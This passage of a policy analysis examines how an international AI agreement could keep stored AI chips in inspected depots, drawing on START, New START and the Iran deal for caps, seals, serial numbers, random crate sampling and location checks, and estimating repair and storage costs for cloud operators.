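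A cap would also keep normal traffic light, since three trucks a week could carry everything it allowed. A party moving its whole stock through five docks would send out 60 trucks on the first day, enough to notice in a photograph even if nobody could see what the trucks carried.

A weekly cap on shipments from depots would have to be high enough to allow repairs. Lenovo, which sells GB300 racks, recommends that customers keep spare trays on site equal to 2 percent of their order, or 2,000 chips for a cluster of 100,000. A cap of 2,000 chips a week would let that cluster's operator replace all its on-site spares every week, far more than most operators would need. A lower cap with an exception for emergencies would probably work better. The exception would also need a limit, since a party planning a breakout could declare an emergency.

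A weekly cap has two other weaknesses. First, a party could withdraw 2,000 chips every week on the pretext of repairs and accumulate them near a hall. After half a year it would have 52,000 chips outside the depot without exceeding the cap. Counting those chips as installed, as the CFE Treaty counted tanks outside its storage sites, would remove most of the benefit of doing this. The agreement could also limit how many chips are out at one time, as the CFE Treaty did with tanks, or require a failed chip to come back for every replacement that leaves. Second, a party with many depots could get around a cap on each one. With ten depots, it could lawfully withdraw an entire stock of 100,000 chips in five weeks, so the cap would have to apply to the party as a whole.

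### Switches and cooling units in another depot

A party that decides to break the agreement can ignore a cap, but it still has to start from wherever its equipment is that day. This is the advantage of a rule that keeps the parts of a cluster in different places. START I's rules on silo-loading machinery worked the same way.

Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" to include networking, power and cooling equipment as well as chips. But their rule on declared facilities applies only to chips, and each party's register only has to list its clusters' interconnects. A depot rule that followed START I would also have to specify where the rest of the equipment may be.

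Lenovo's product guide lists what is in a GB300 rack. The third column multiplies the quantities by 1,389.

| Part | In one rack | In 100,000 chips' worth of racks | Could the chips run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays, which hold the chips | 18 | 25,002 | No |
| Switch trays, which connect the chips within the rack | 9 | 12,501 | Probably, with slower connections |
| Cable cartridges, which link the two kinds of tray | 4 | 5,556 | Probably, with slower connections |
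| Cooling unit, which circulates the coolant | 1 | 1,389 | No |
| Manifolds, the pipes that distribute the coolant | 2 | 2,778 | No |

Without the switch trays, the chips would be slower but still usable. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, which describes the similar GB200 rack, lists a capacity of 57.6 terabits a second in each direction for each switch tray. Nine trays provide 518 terabits, or 7.2 for each chip. Each chip also has its own 0.4-terabit connection to the network outside the rack. A party without switch trays could probably use that network instead and run each compute tray as a separate server with four chips. Its connections would be 18 times slower, but engineers trained large models on H100 servers with eight chips each before 72-chip racks existed.

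The switches and optical parts that connect racks matter more for large training runs. Without them, each rack is a separate machine with 72 chips. At the rates used above for H100-equivalents, one rack would need 406 days to reach 10^24 operations. With GB300 chips at 8-bit precision, it would need about 80 days. But a party could still use all 1,389 racks at once to run copies of a finished model, because that requires little communication between racks.

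The party might also take replacement switches and optical parts from ordinary data centers, which are full of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that if a treaty limited the connections between groups of chips, parties could easily change the limits by swapping network equipment. That would help if larger training runs became safe, but it would also make it easy for any party to escape the limits. The paper also warns that a connection of only 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a group of chips take part in a distributed training run. Such a connection would be a poor substitute for faster links when training a very large model. Exchanging the 16 terabits of corrections for a trillion parameters would take almost nine hours, so each group would have to work alone for days at a time.

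Cooling units would be harder to do without than switch trays. Lenovo's racks draw about 135 kilowatts each and transfer some 90 percent of their heat to liquid, so a rack with no coolant flowing would overheat almost immediately. The whole stock would need about 190 megawatts of cooling. A party could substitute other cooling units, but they would need the right connections and enough capacity, and manufacturers already have long backlogs of orders. If the agreement allows only one kind of part to be kept apart from the chips, the cooling units are a better choice than the switch trays.

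The delays from several depots would not add up, because trucks could leave all of them at the same time and the party would wait only for the slowest delivery. The benefit would again be warning. One truckload of chips might be going for repair, and one truckload of cooling units might be replacing old ones. If many trucks of both kinds headed for the same hall, the owner would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

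### Racks in pieces

An agreement could also require owners to take the trays out of the racks. The trays are easy to handle. According to Lenovo, a compute tray weighs 29 kg and a switch tray 17 kg. TechRadar reports that the power, coolant and data connectors line up as a tray slides in.

A stock of 100,000 chips has 37,503 trays of both kinds. Assuming one person can refit a tray in ten minutes, the whole job takes about 6,250 hours of work, or four days for 200 people on eight-hour shifts. Four days is more delay than 1,000 km of road would add, but a state could shorten it to less than a day by using 1,000 people. Taking the trays apart would add several weeks with GB300s, but the Vera Rubin design removes most of that work.

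Crews would also have to test any rack they rebuilt from loose trays. Lenovo tests each complete rack at the factory so that customers can use it directly, but that test would not cover the rebuilt rack. Crews would have to fill it with coolant too, as they would any stored rack, because Lenovo ships its racks with pressurized nitrogen in the cooling pipes.

Crews could do much of this work before anyone outside knew about it. If the trays and the empty racks are in the same depot, the owner can assemble them indoors and send out finished racks. Disassembly would then delay the breakout by several days but add no warning time, unless inspectors were inside the depot. If the switch trays were in a second depot, the owner would first have to bring them to the compute trays. The switch trays weigh about 213 tonnes in total, so this would take a dozen trucks.

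## How would inspectors know that stored chips are in the depot and stay there?

A depot adds warning time only if someone notices chips leaving it. The owner of 100,000 stored chips could ship them all out in about three days, so inspectors who checked the stock against a list twice a year would probably find out too late. START I and New START tracked declared missiles well, and most of their methods would work for chips. Finding chips that an owner never declared would be much harder.

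### How the missile treaties kept count

The two sides in START I used data exchanges, notices and on-site inspections to check that forces were within the limits and to detect and deter cheating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required each party to send full data on its missiles, launchers and bombers within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and to update the data every six months. Between updates, each party had five days to report any change, including the accidental loss of a missile. For missiles built for mobile launchers, the data included a serial number, which the treaty called a "unique identifier".

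When a party moved a stored missile between facilities, it had to notify the other side within 48 hours of the missile's arrival. The notice listed both facilities, the departure and arrival dates, and the means of transport. Because a journey could last 30 days, the other side might not learn of it until 32 days after the missile left. These notices kept the database accurate but came too late to warn the other side of a move. START I did require advance notice of some other events. For example, a party had to give 24 hours' notice before relocating a deployed mobile launcher and 30 days' notice before missiles appeared at a new facility.

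Each side could also count the other's mobile missiles as they left the factory. The Congressional Research Service describes a fence around the whole plant with a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a first stage. Inspectors at the gate had scales and measuring devices to tell whether a vehicle was carrying one. New START dropped this arrangement and instead required each party to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. It also extended serial numbers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it limited.

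START I had nine kinds of inspection and New START had two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Type One inspections took place at missile, submarine and bomber bases, where inspectors checked the declared numbers of deployed and non-deployed weapons and the warheads on the deployed ones. Type Two inspections covered non-deployed weapons at other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could also use Type Two inspections to confirm that a party had not resumed using sites it had taken off its list.

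Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten Type One and eight Type Two, compared with 28 under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers the totals equivalent, because one Type One inspection could check data that took two inspections to check under START I.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* describes how inspectors checked stored missiles. The owner used its own technology to mark each missile's first stage with the missile's serial number, repeated the number on the launch canister, and could never change it. Inspectors could read the number of every stored missile on the site when the owner stopped movements for the inspection, except those in certain test launchers. They had scale diagrams of each site showing its boundary, storage buildings, and road and rail entrances. They named the site they wanted to see within four hours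 of landing in the country, so the owner had little time to rearrange anything.

### The same checks at a depot

Each of these methods has a counterpart for chips. The seals and cameras come from the Iran deal, which used them to monitor stored centrifuges.

| Method | Precedent | At a chip depot |
|---|---|---|
| Database | START I and New START | Number, model and location of all chips, updated after every change |
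| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles under START I, all missiles under New START | On the circuit board, the rack and the crate |
| Counting at the gate | Missile factories under START I | At chip factories and at each depot |
| Notice of transit | After arrival under START I | Before departure |
| Seals and cameras | Iran deal | On every crate, and at every door |
| Site inspection | Type Two under New START | At short notice, with crates chosen at random |

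Serial numbers may work better for chips than they did for missiles. Chip manufacturers already number their products and keep sales records, so inspectors could check an owner's list of chips against the manufacturer's records, which are often kept in another country. For missiles, the owner's government controlled all the records. The same problem would arise if a country made its own AI chips.

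A few people could read every crate label in a depot in a day, since 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks would fill only 1,389 crates. But a label shows only what the owner wrote on the crate. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the crate since inspectors last looked inside. Inspectors would have to apply the seals themselves, each with a random pattern that they photograph and later compare.

Counting chips at the depot gate would be harder than counting missiles at a factory. START I's inspectors could ignore small vehicles because a missile's first stage would not fit in them. A crated rack needs a truck, but a single compute tray fits in a car, so if the depot stored loose trays, guards would have to search every vehicle that left. Complete, sealed racks would be easier to count, and that is probably worth more than the few days of delay gained by making owners take racks apart.

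Owners would have to give notice before chips left the depot, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because notice given on START I's schedule could arrive when the chips were already running. An owner planning a breakout would not give notice, but even a single truck leaving without it would be a violation, and a camera at the gate would record it.

### How many crates to open

Suppose the owner has emptied 14 of the 1,389 crates, or 1 percent, and forged the seals. If inspectors open *n* crates at random out of *N*, and *k* are empty, the chance that they miss all the empty ones is approximately

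(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

With *n* = 270, this is about 5 percent, so inspectors who open 270 crates, less than a fifth of the total, have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty. The table uses the exact formula, which gives a minimum of 267 crates. Its third column shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10^24 operations, the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft, using their assumptions for H100s.

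| Empty crates | Missing chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Crates to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 162 days | 1,320 |
| 14 | 1,008 | 12 days | 267 |
| 139 | 10,008 | 28 hours | 29 |

Inspectors can easily detect a large theft, but sampling would almost never reveal that a rack or two is missing. Losing 1,008 chips matters little under a cap on installed computing, but under a ban on large training runs, those chips could complete a prohibited run in less than two weeks.

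Ten inspectors working in pairs could open 267 crates in about 18 hours, or two to three working days, if each pair needs 20 minutes per crate. It would be better to open them all in one visit than to spread the work out. If inspectors opened 60 crates a month, they would have a 46 percent chance of finding an empty one on each visit and would need five months to reach a 95 percent chance.

Inspectors should also count every tray in the crates they open. An owner could remove 1,008 chips by taking one tray from each of 252 crates instead of emptying 14. Inspectors would then need to open only 15 crates to have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing tray, so an owner trying to avoid detection would do better to empty a few crates completely.

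The sample has to be random, and the owner must not be able to move crates once the inspectors have announced their visit. New START's rule on stopping movements would be worth copying.

### A chip in a crate can't answer

Engineers are developing a way to locate chips without visiting them. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Given the speed of light in fiber, a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km away, since the signal must travel both ways. Slow equipment makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone extracts its secret signing key. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

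A server can't locate a stored chip from its replies, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply. A chip that doesn't answer might be in its crate, on a truck, destroyed, or running in a hall with no outside connection, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the missing reply. A tracking device with its own battery could report the crate's position, but the owner could take the chips out and leave the device behind. Inspectors could connect a few trays to a test bench during a visit, but this would add little information about location because they would already be at the depot.

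Location checks are more useful after chips leave the depot. If a chip had to confirm its location before it would run, a stolen chip would either be unusable or reveal where it was. That would require a technical lock, which current proposals for location checks do not include.

Nvidia introduced a chip-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could check which chips they had and where they were. Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery. Both measures are meant to prevent smuggling, but the tool would not help with chips that customers keep in boxes.

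The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would go further. It would make chipmakers track exported AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had received any, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three main ways to do this: regular on-site audits, certificates from US companies that they still control their chips, and location signals of the kind described above. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods.

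Chipmakers disagree about whether the signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the evidence is one politician's account of a conversation, though the working demonstration makes it more plausible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signals to be the cheapest option.

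A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate has included it in its version of the annual defense bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. In mid-November the two chambers were still negotiating and expected to publish a final text in December. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require the new measures.

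The Chip Security Act would only partly support a depot rule. It applies to chips abroad, so it would not cover a depot in the United States. Of the three main methods, only an audit can count chips that are switched off. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might be able to predict and prepare for. New START's inspectors avoided this problem by naming the site only after they had landed.

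*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. This is especially true of stored chips.

### Counting the depot or checking the hall

All of this assumes that inspectors go to the depot and count the chips. They could instead check that there are no surplus chips in the places where chips could run.

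*Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposed that Russia and the United States move their short-range nuclear weapons in Europe to a few central stores and promise to keep them there in peacetime. Russia says it keeps all such weapons in central storage, which Podvig and Serrat take to mean twelve national-level sites. The United States keeps some of its bombs in vaults under aircraft shelters at bases in Europe.

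Inspectors would never enter those stores. Each side would give the other only the stores' coordinates and perimeter outlines. Inspectors would instead pick bases at random from those where weapons might otherwise be kept, and visit them to confirm that no weapons were there.

Podvig and Serrat see several advantages in this. Neither side has to reveal how many warheads it has, which was a serious obstacle in all earlier attempts to reach an agreement. Neither has to let foreigners into its most sensitive buildings. The inspections are also simpler, because the storage halls at the bases should be empty and contain few secrets. If inspectors find a suspicious object, the host can use a radiation detector to show that it is not nuclear. At a site full of real warheads, the same detector might reveal secrets about their design.

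A party could still deploy weapons briefly by loading them onto aircraft near a central store and flying them to almost any base. But keeping warheads at a base for long requires bunkers, ventilation and maintenance equipment, which a party can remove and inspectors can look for. UNIDIR studied the approach further in *Evidence of Absence* (2018) and later tested ways to confirm the absence of warheads in a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland. *Non-Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Podvig, 2023) is a chapter in the report on that experiment.

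Inspection visits would work well for a data hall that an agreement requires to be empty. An empty hall is easy to recognize, and inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's customers or software. Refilling a large hall would take about a month, so inspectors who visited every two weeks would find the work no more than about half done. The visits could follow a fixed schedule, because an owner could not easily hide hundreds of racks. Between visits, a meter on the power line would show whether any racks were running. It would not detect racks that were installed but switched off, so the visits would still be necessary.

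It works less well for a data center that is allowed to operate. At the bases, the permitted number of warheads is zero, so a single warhead proves a violation. A data center with 51,000 chips looks much like one with the 50,000 it is allowed, so inspectors would have to count. Location technology could help, because the chips in a working hall are switched on and can respond to a signal. Inspectors could collect signed replies from the declared chips and then look for hardware that had not replied.

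Chips are also much easier to store than warheads. Podvig and Serrat rely on the fact that few buildings can hold a warhead for long, whereas chips need only a dry room. Inspectors could not check every warehouse, so they would have to check the sites that could power and cool large numbers of chips. These sites are fewer and easier to see from above.

The two agreements differ most in their purpose. Podvig and Serrat's proposal does not limit how many warheads a side has, so nobody needs to know the total. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might need to know how many chips exist, because 14 missing racks could train a forbidden model in a secret cluster, and inspectors who checked only declared halls would not notice that the racks were missing. Checking the halls is enough to stop a party from putting its withdrawn chips back, but to stop secret training runs, inspectors also have to count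 the chips in the depot.

### Ways around the rule

*Chips that the owner never declared* are the most serious problem, because no inspection of a depot can reveal them. START I addressed this partly by counting mobile missiles at the factory gate. It also allowed "suspect-site inspections", which the U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists among its inspection types. Scher and colleagues' draft would have inspectors monitor chip production to track new chips from the factory, but monitoring would start after companies had sold millions of chips. If a country has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, an illustrative figure, and the first count misses 2 percent, the register will be missing 100,000, as many as the whole depot holds.

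Manufacturers' records would reduce the error but not remove it, because chips change hands after the first sale. Infobae reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it follows export laws. Nvidia has called the diversion that authorities and journalists have found "insignificant" compared with China's existing capacity. Even if Nvidia is right, a number of chips too small to matter to Chinese industry could be enough for a banned training run.

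Human sources may be the best way to find undeclared stored chips. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The technical layers would reveal little about an undeclared chip that is switched off, but someone who drove it to a warehouse or paid the warehouse's rent might report it.

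*Dummies and older chips* could replace the real stock. An owner could fill a crate with metal of the right weight, or with old chips under new labels. Inspectors who opened the crate would probably notice the metal. New START required each party to exhibit new types of weapon so that the other side knew their distinguishing features, and chipmakers could exhibit new trays for the same reason. A failed chip would be a better dummy because it looks like a working one. If 2 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed in a year, the owner would have 2,000 of them. Inspectors could detect failed and old chips by running a few trays on a test bench, because a failed chip can't sign a reply and an old one would sign with the wrong identity. Destroying failed chips under supervision would prevent owners from using them as dummies.

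*Transit* is another way to keep chips outside the depot. START's 30-day limit on transit would be far too long for trucks that can cover 1,000 km in a day. An owner could keep the same racks outside the depots 97 percent of the time by sending them back and forth between two depots, taking 30 days for each trip and stopping for one day in between. A three-day limit would be enough for most routes within a country. Shipments by sea would need longer and could travel under seal.

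New START also had a small gap that a chip treaty should avoid. If a missile facility had several separate parts, inspectors could not examine a container on the roads between them until it reached the part under inspection. Under the same rule, an owner with a depot spread over a large campus could keep chips on trucks between its parts until the inspectors left. A depot should therefore be a single fenced site, with all its gates closed to outgoing traffic during an inspection.

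START I's rule for relocating mobile launchers is a better model. When a road-mobile launcher traveled outside its deployment area, the owner's report on the journey had to include the launcher's position at least once every four days. Trucks carrying chips could easily record their position every hour, and inspectors could compare those positions with the gate records at both ends.

*Storage abroad* is difficult because companies own chips in many countries. Articles IV and XIII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) banned the parties from basing their missiles, launchers and bombers outside their own territory and from transferring them to third parties. A similar ban would force cloud companies to bring home the spare chips they store abroad, even those meant for overseas data centers. The alternative is to put depots in other countries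 and let inspectors visit them, but this needs the host's consent. Podvig and Serrat expect the same difficulty with American bombs in Europe, where inspections would require the approval of each host country as well as the United States.

A party might be able to train a model without owning or moving any chips. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers abroad that use Nvidia chips. The chips stay installed in their declared hall, and the depot's records remain correct while the renter trains its model. A depot rule can't detect this because it covers only chips that nobody is using. To detect it, inspectors or data center operators would have to check what the running chips are doing and for whom.

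## What would it cost cloud operators to keep stored chips off site?

A depot rule would barely affect repairs if a cloud operator could keep spares equal to about 2 percent of a data center's chips on site. The rule would cost operators more when it delayed new chips bound for a hall that was ready for them. It would also burden small operators and remote data centers more than large data centers near a depot.

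### One failed chip stops the job

In synchronized training, all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next, so if one chip stops, the others wait. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, they replace the faulty server and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint.

A single chip rarely fails, but a large cluster has so many parts that failures are frequent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that if an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably lose a network link within the first half hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

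Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026), the most detailed recent record, classifies 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. The chips' memory was the largest single cause, at 23 percent, while faulty computation on the chip itself caused only 7 percent. The job still spent at least 95 percent of its time training.

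When Meta trained on 100,000 chips, it had a failure every 18 minutes, and each restart took up to 10 minutes. That left 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. Meta's engineers raised that share to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups, so that a failure stopped only one group. They also keep a few chips on standby. Without them, finding a replacement could take up to five minutes, because the job had to return all its chips and request a new set from Meta's internal cloud.

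### Spares that are already running

Standby chips like Meta's are often called hot spares. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator for planning them, describes how operators arrange them. Some servers are assigned to the job from the start and can take over at once, others stay switched on nearby, and a third group does different work until the job needs it. In one illustrative setup, a job that needs 4,096 servers has 32 on immediate standby.

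The number of hot spares an operator needs depends on how many servers are out of service at once. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that in a cluster of 2,880 chips observed for 160 days, an average of 3.8 percent of the eight-chip servers were faulty, and the share was above 7.2 percent 1 percent of the time. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that large, experienced providers keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers as hot spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) projects from two and a half years of records on a university system that operators would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their jobs use.

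Hot spares are installed, so they would count as chips in service and be exempt from the depot rule. The agreement would have to say so clearly. If inspectors treated idle chips in running servers as stored and sent them to a depot, large training jobs would make almost no progress. Meta's largest job failed every 18 minutes, and a truck bringing a replacement from a depot 100 km away would take hours to arrive.

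The rule would affect boxed spares, which technicians use to repair a failed server after a hot spare has taken its place. An operator can wait longer for boxed spares if it has enough hot spares.

### What technicians replace

Many failures need no new part. Resetting a chip or rebooting its server often clears the fault, though Cui and colleagues report that staff replaced chips that kept producing certain memory errors. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips but mentions only one chip replacement. The training job could not restart with fewer than 60 servers, and the cluster had 3 more installed as spares. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

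To replace a part in a 72-chip rack, technicians normally swap a whole four-chip tray, according to RDP, an Indian server vendor. The tray's coolant connections close when detached, so technicians don't have to drain the rack. The manufacturer often controls how fast repairs go. In its *DGX GB200 Service Manual*, NVIDIA tells customers to get a return authorization and use only the parts it sends. The manual lists power supplies, their management module and cache drives as parts that customers can obtain for replacement on site. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* reserve several jobs on a GB300 rack, such as changing a switch tray, for trained technicians. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly released hardware, found that repair times depended mostly on the schedules of the outside firms that serviced the chips.

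Operators and manufacturers already store some spares off site. RDP advises customers to negotiate for a parts depot in their own country and for advance replacement, in which the vendor sends the new part before it receives the broken one. Next-business-day contracts are common for smaller parts such as power supplies. An agreement could count vendors' existing warehouses as declared depots, which would make the rule cheaper to introduce. The agreement would have to cover these warehouses anyway, because a tray in a vendor's warehouse can go into a data hall as easily as one an operator owns.

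### How many boxed spares a data center needs

A common estimate is that 9 percent of data center GPUs fail each year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and their memory 72. Scaled up to a year, that gives

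(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9.1%.

This is a rate of interruptions, not all of which led to a new chip. Lablup's 17 failures give 22 percent a year by the same method, but its single replacement gives only 1.3 percent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server, and each server has eight chips, they come to between 3 and 7.5 percent per chip per year. Nine percent is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the true replacement rate could be several times lower, or higher for a badly run or very new cluster.

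At a 9 percent annual failure rate, a data center with 100,000 chips has about 25 failures a day, or 173 a week. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is the square root of the mean, about 13. With weekly deliveries, a stock of about 212 spares, three standard deviations above the mean, would run out only about once in ten years. With daily deliveries, the same method gives 40 spares. But technicians change whole trays, so each failure uses four chips from the stock. The data center would need about 850 spare chips with weekly deliveries or 160 with daily ones, both under 1 percent of the cluster.

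The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. The last row uses the rate that Nanos and colleagues assume for good providers, one failure per 25,000 chip-hours, and treats every failure as needing a new tray, so it is close to a worst case.

| Trays replaced per chip per year | Basis | Spare chips on site, weekly delivery | Spare chips on site, daily delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Lablup's one replacement | 160 | 40 |
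| 9% | Meta's interruptions from chips and memory | 850 | 160 |
| 35% | Assumption by Nanos and colleagues | 3,000 | 500 |

An on-site allowance of 2 percent, or 2,000 chips, would cover weekly resupply for replacement rates up to about 23 percent a year. A 9 percent failure rate would require 850 chips, less than half the allowance. With this allowance, a large operator's repairs would cost about the same as before.

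START I allowed a similar margin of spare missiles at silo bases, 2 or 4 percent for a base with 100 silos. It set a fixed number per base, but chip clusters vary so much in size that a percentage makes more sense. Two details of the START I rule are worth copying. Article IV, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, allowed spares only of the types specified for each base, and it banned prototype missiles from bases. A chip allowance should likewise cover only the models a site already runs. Otherwise an operator could keep its newest and fastest chips as "spares" for an old cluster.

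A depot rule would also have to treat repair shops as declared sites, as START I did, because failed trays hold many working chips. Assuming a repair takes 30 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 740 trays in repair at any time. These trays hold almost 3,000 chips, and in most of them three of the four chips still work. Trays waiting at the data center for collection should also count toward the 2 percent allowance. Otherwise, an operator could build up a second stock of mostly working chips by calling the trays broken.

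### What a slower repair costs

Suppose that without the allowance, an operator had no boxed spares on site and every repair took an extra day. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, which Nanos and colleagues assume for GB300 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips earns $9.6 million a day. If only the four chips in each failed tray were idle, the delay would cost about $9,500 a day, or 0.1 percent of the cluster's income.

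The loss could be much larger, because a 72-chip rack works as one machine. According to Nanos and colleagues, one failure can take 64 chips in such a rack out of use. On that assumption, adding a day to every repair would cost about $150,000 a day, or 1.6 percent of income. That comes to $55 million a year, so operators would have good reason to fight for an on-site allowance.

Cloud operators already lose far more output to failures than to idle spares. In the example shown in SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a cluster of 5,184 chips loses 12.9 percent of its output to downtime at a well-run provider and 27.7 percent at a weaker one, while keeping 32 chips idle as spares reduces output by 0.62 percent. Both providers keep the same number of spares, so the difference comes from how often the hardware fails, how quickly staff notice, and how long repairs and restarts take. A depot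 rule with a reasonable on-site allowance would not change these factors.

Data from the cluster in *InfiniteHBD* also suggest that a day's drive would add little to a typical repair. The share of servers out of service equals the failure rate multiplied by the average length of an outage. If each chip failed at 9 percent a year, a server with eight chips would fail 0.72 times a year. For 3.8 percent of servers to be out at any time, the average outage would have to last about 19 days. Some of those servers may have been waiting for tests or for a decision on whether to replace them, but few can have been waiting only for a delivery.

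### What idle chips cost

A stored chip loses value while it earns nothing. If 10,000 chips cost $30,000 each and their owner spreads the price evenly over five years, they lose about $164,000 in value a day, or about $1.15 million for each week in storage.

The price is now higher. Data Gravity calls $3 million the most-quoted price for a 72-chip GB200 rack, or about $41,700 a chip, including its share of the switches and cooling equipment. The five-year service life is an assumption about accounting practice, and some people think the chips wear out sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an unnamed Alphabet specialist who said the chips last one to three years under heavy use. A life that short would mean replacing at least a third of them every year, far more than Lablup's record suggests, but the table includes three years as a cautious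 case.

Rent is a better measure of the loss when customers are waiting for chips. Nanos and colleagues use rents of $2.40 per chip-hour for the B200, an older model, at cheaper providers in August 2025, and $4 for the GB300. Rent overstates the loss somewhat, because an owner saves electricity while its chips are off.

| Measure of the loss on 10,000 idle chips | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|
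| $30,000 a chip, five years | $164,000 | $1.15 million |
| $41,700 a chip, five years | $228,000 | $1.6 million |
| $41,700 a chip, three years | $380,000 | $2.7 million |
| Rent at $2.40 an hour | $576,000 | $4 million |
| Rent at $4 an hour | $960,000 | $6.7 million |

Most of this loss would occur even without a depot. Chips waiting for power are idle wherever their owner keeps them, a limit on installed computing would idle the withdrawn chips, and operators buy spares to hold in reserve. The depot adds to the loss only when a chip could have been running but is still in transit from the depot.

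The cost would be modest for a new hall if the operator could plan ahead. Three extra days for 10,000 chips would cost at most $2.9 million in lost rent, about 0.7 percent of what the chips cost. The operator could avoid most of that loss by having the first trucks arrive as the hall opened.

Waiting out a notice period could cost an operator more than driving the chips from the depot. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice. An operator that could give notice only once its hall was ready would lose up to $13.4 million in rental income on 10,000 chips, or 3 percent of the chips' price. Letting operators file notice in advance, with a date they can postpone, would avoid this loss without giving the other side less warning.

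The weekly cap on withdrawals discussed earlier would cost far more. At 2,000 chips a week, a new hall for 50,000 chips would take 25 weeks to fill. The average chip would wait 12 weeks, and the operator would lose about $400 million in rent, almost a fifth of what the chips cost. An agreement that allowed some growth would need a separate procedure for new halls, letting the parties approve the whole transfer at once.

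Repairs alone would also exceed a national cap of that size. A hypothetical country with 5 million chips and a 9 percent annual failure rate would have about 8,600 failures a week. Replacing a whole tray for each failure would take almost 35,000 chips a week out of the depots. If the cap were high enough to allow this, a country could hide a sizable breakout under it. It would be better to let replacements leave only in exchange for failed trays, much as Iran could take out stored centrifuges only to replace broken ones. The number of chips outside the depots would then stay the same however many failed.

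### Building and guarding depots

Operators don't seem to publish what it costs to guard stored chips, so this is only a rough estimate. A stock of 100,000 chips fills 1,389 crated racks. If each rack needs 6 square meters, including space for forklifts, the depot needs about 8,300 square meters. At $150 per square meter a year, rent comes to $1.25 million. Keeping ten guards on duty at all times takes about 49 employees, who cost $3.9 million a year at $80,000 each. The total is a little over $5 million a year, for a stock worth about $4.2 billion at Data Gravity's figure.

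The estimate leaves out inspectors and insurance. Insurance could be the largest item, because insurers might not like having so much valuable equipment in one building. Even if the true cost were five times the estimate, it would be well under 1 percent of the chips' value each year.

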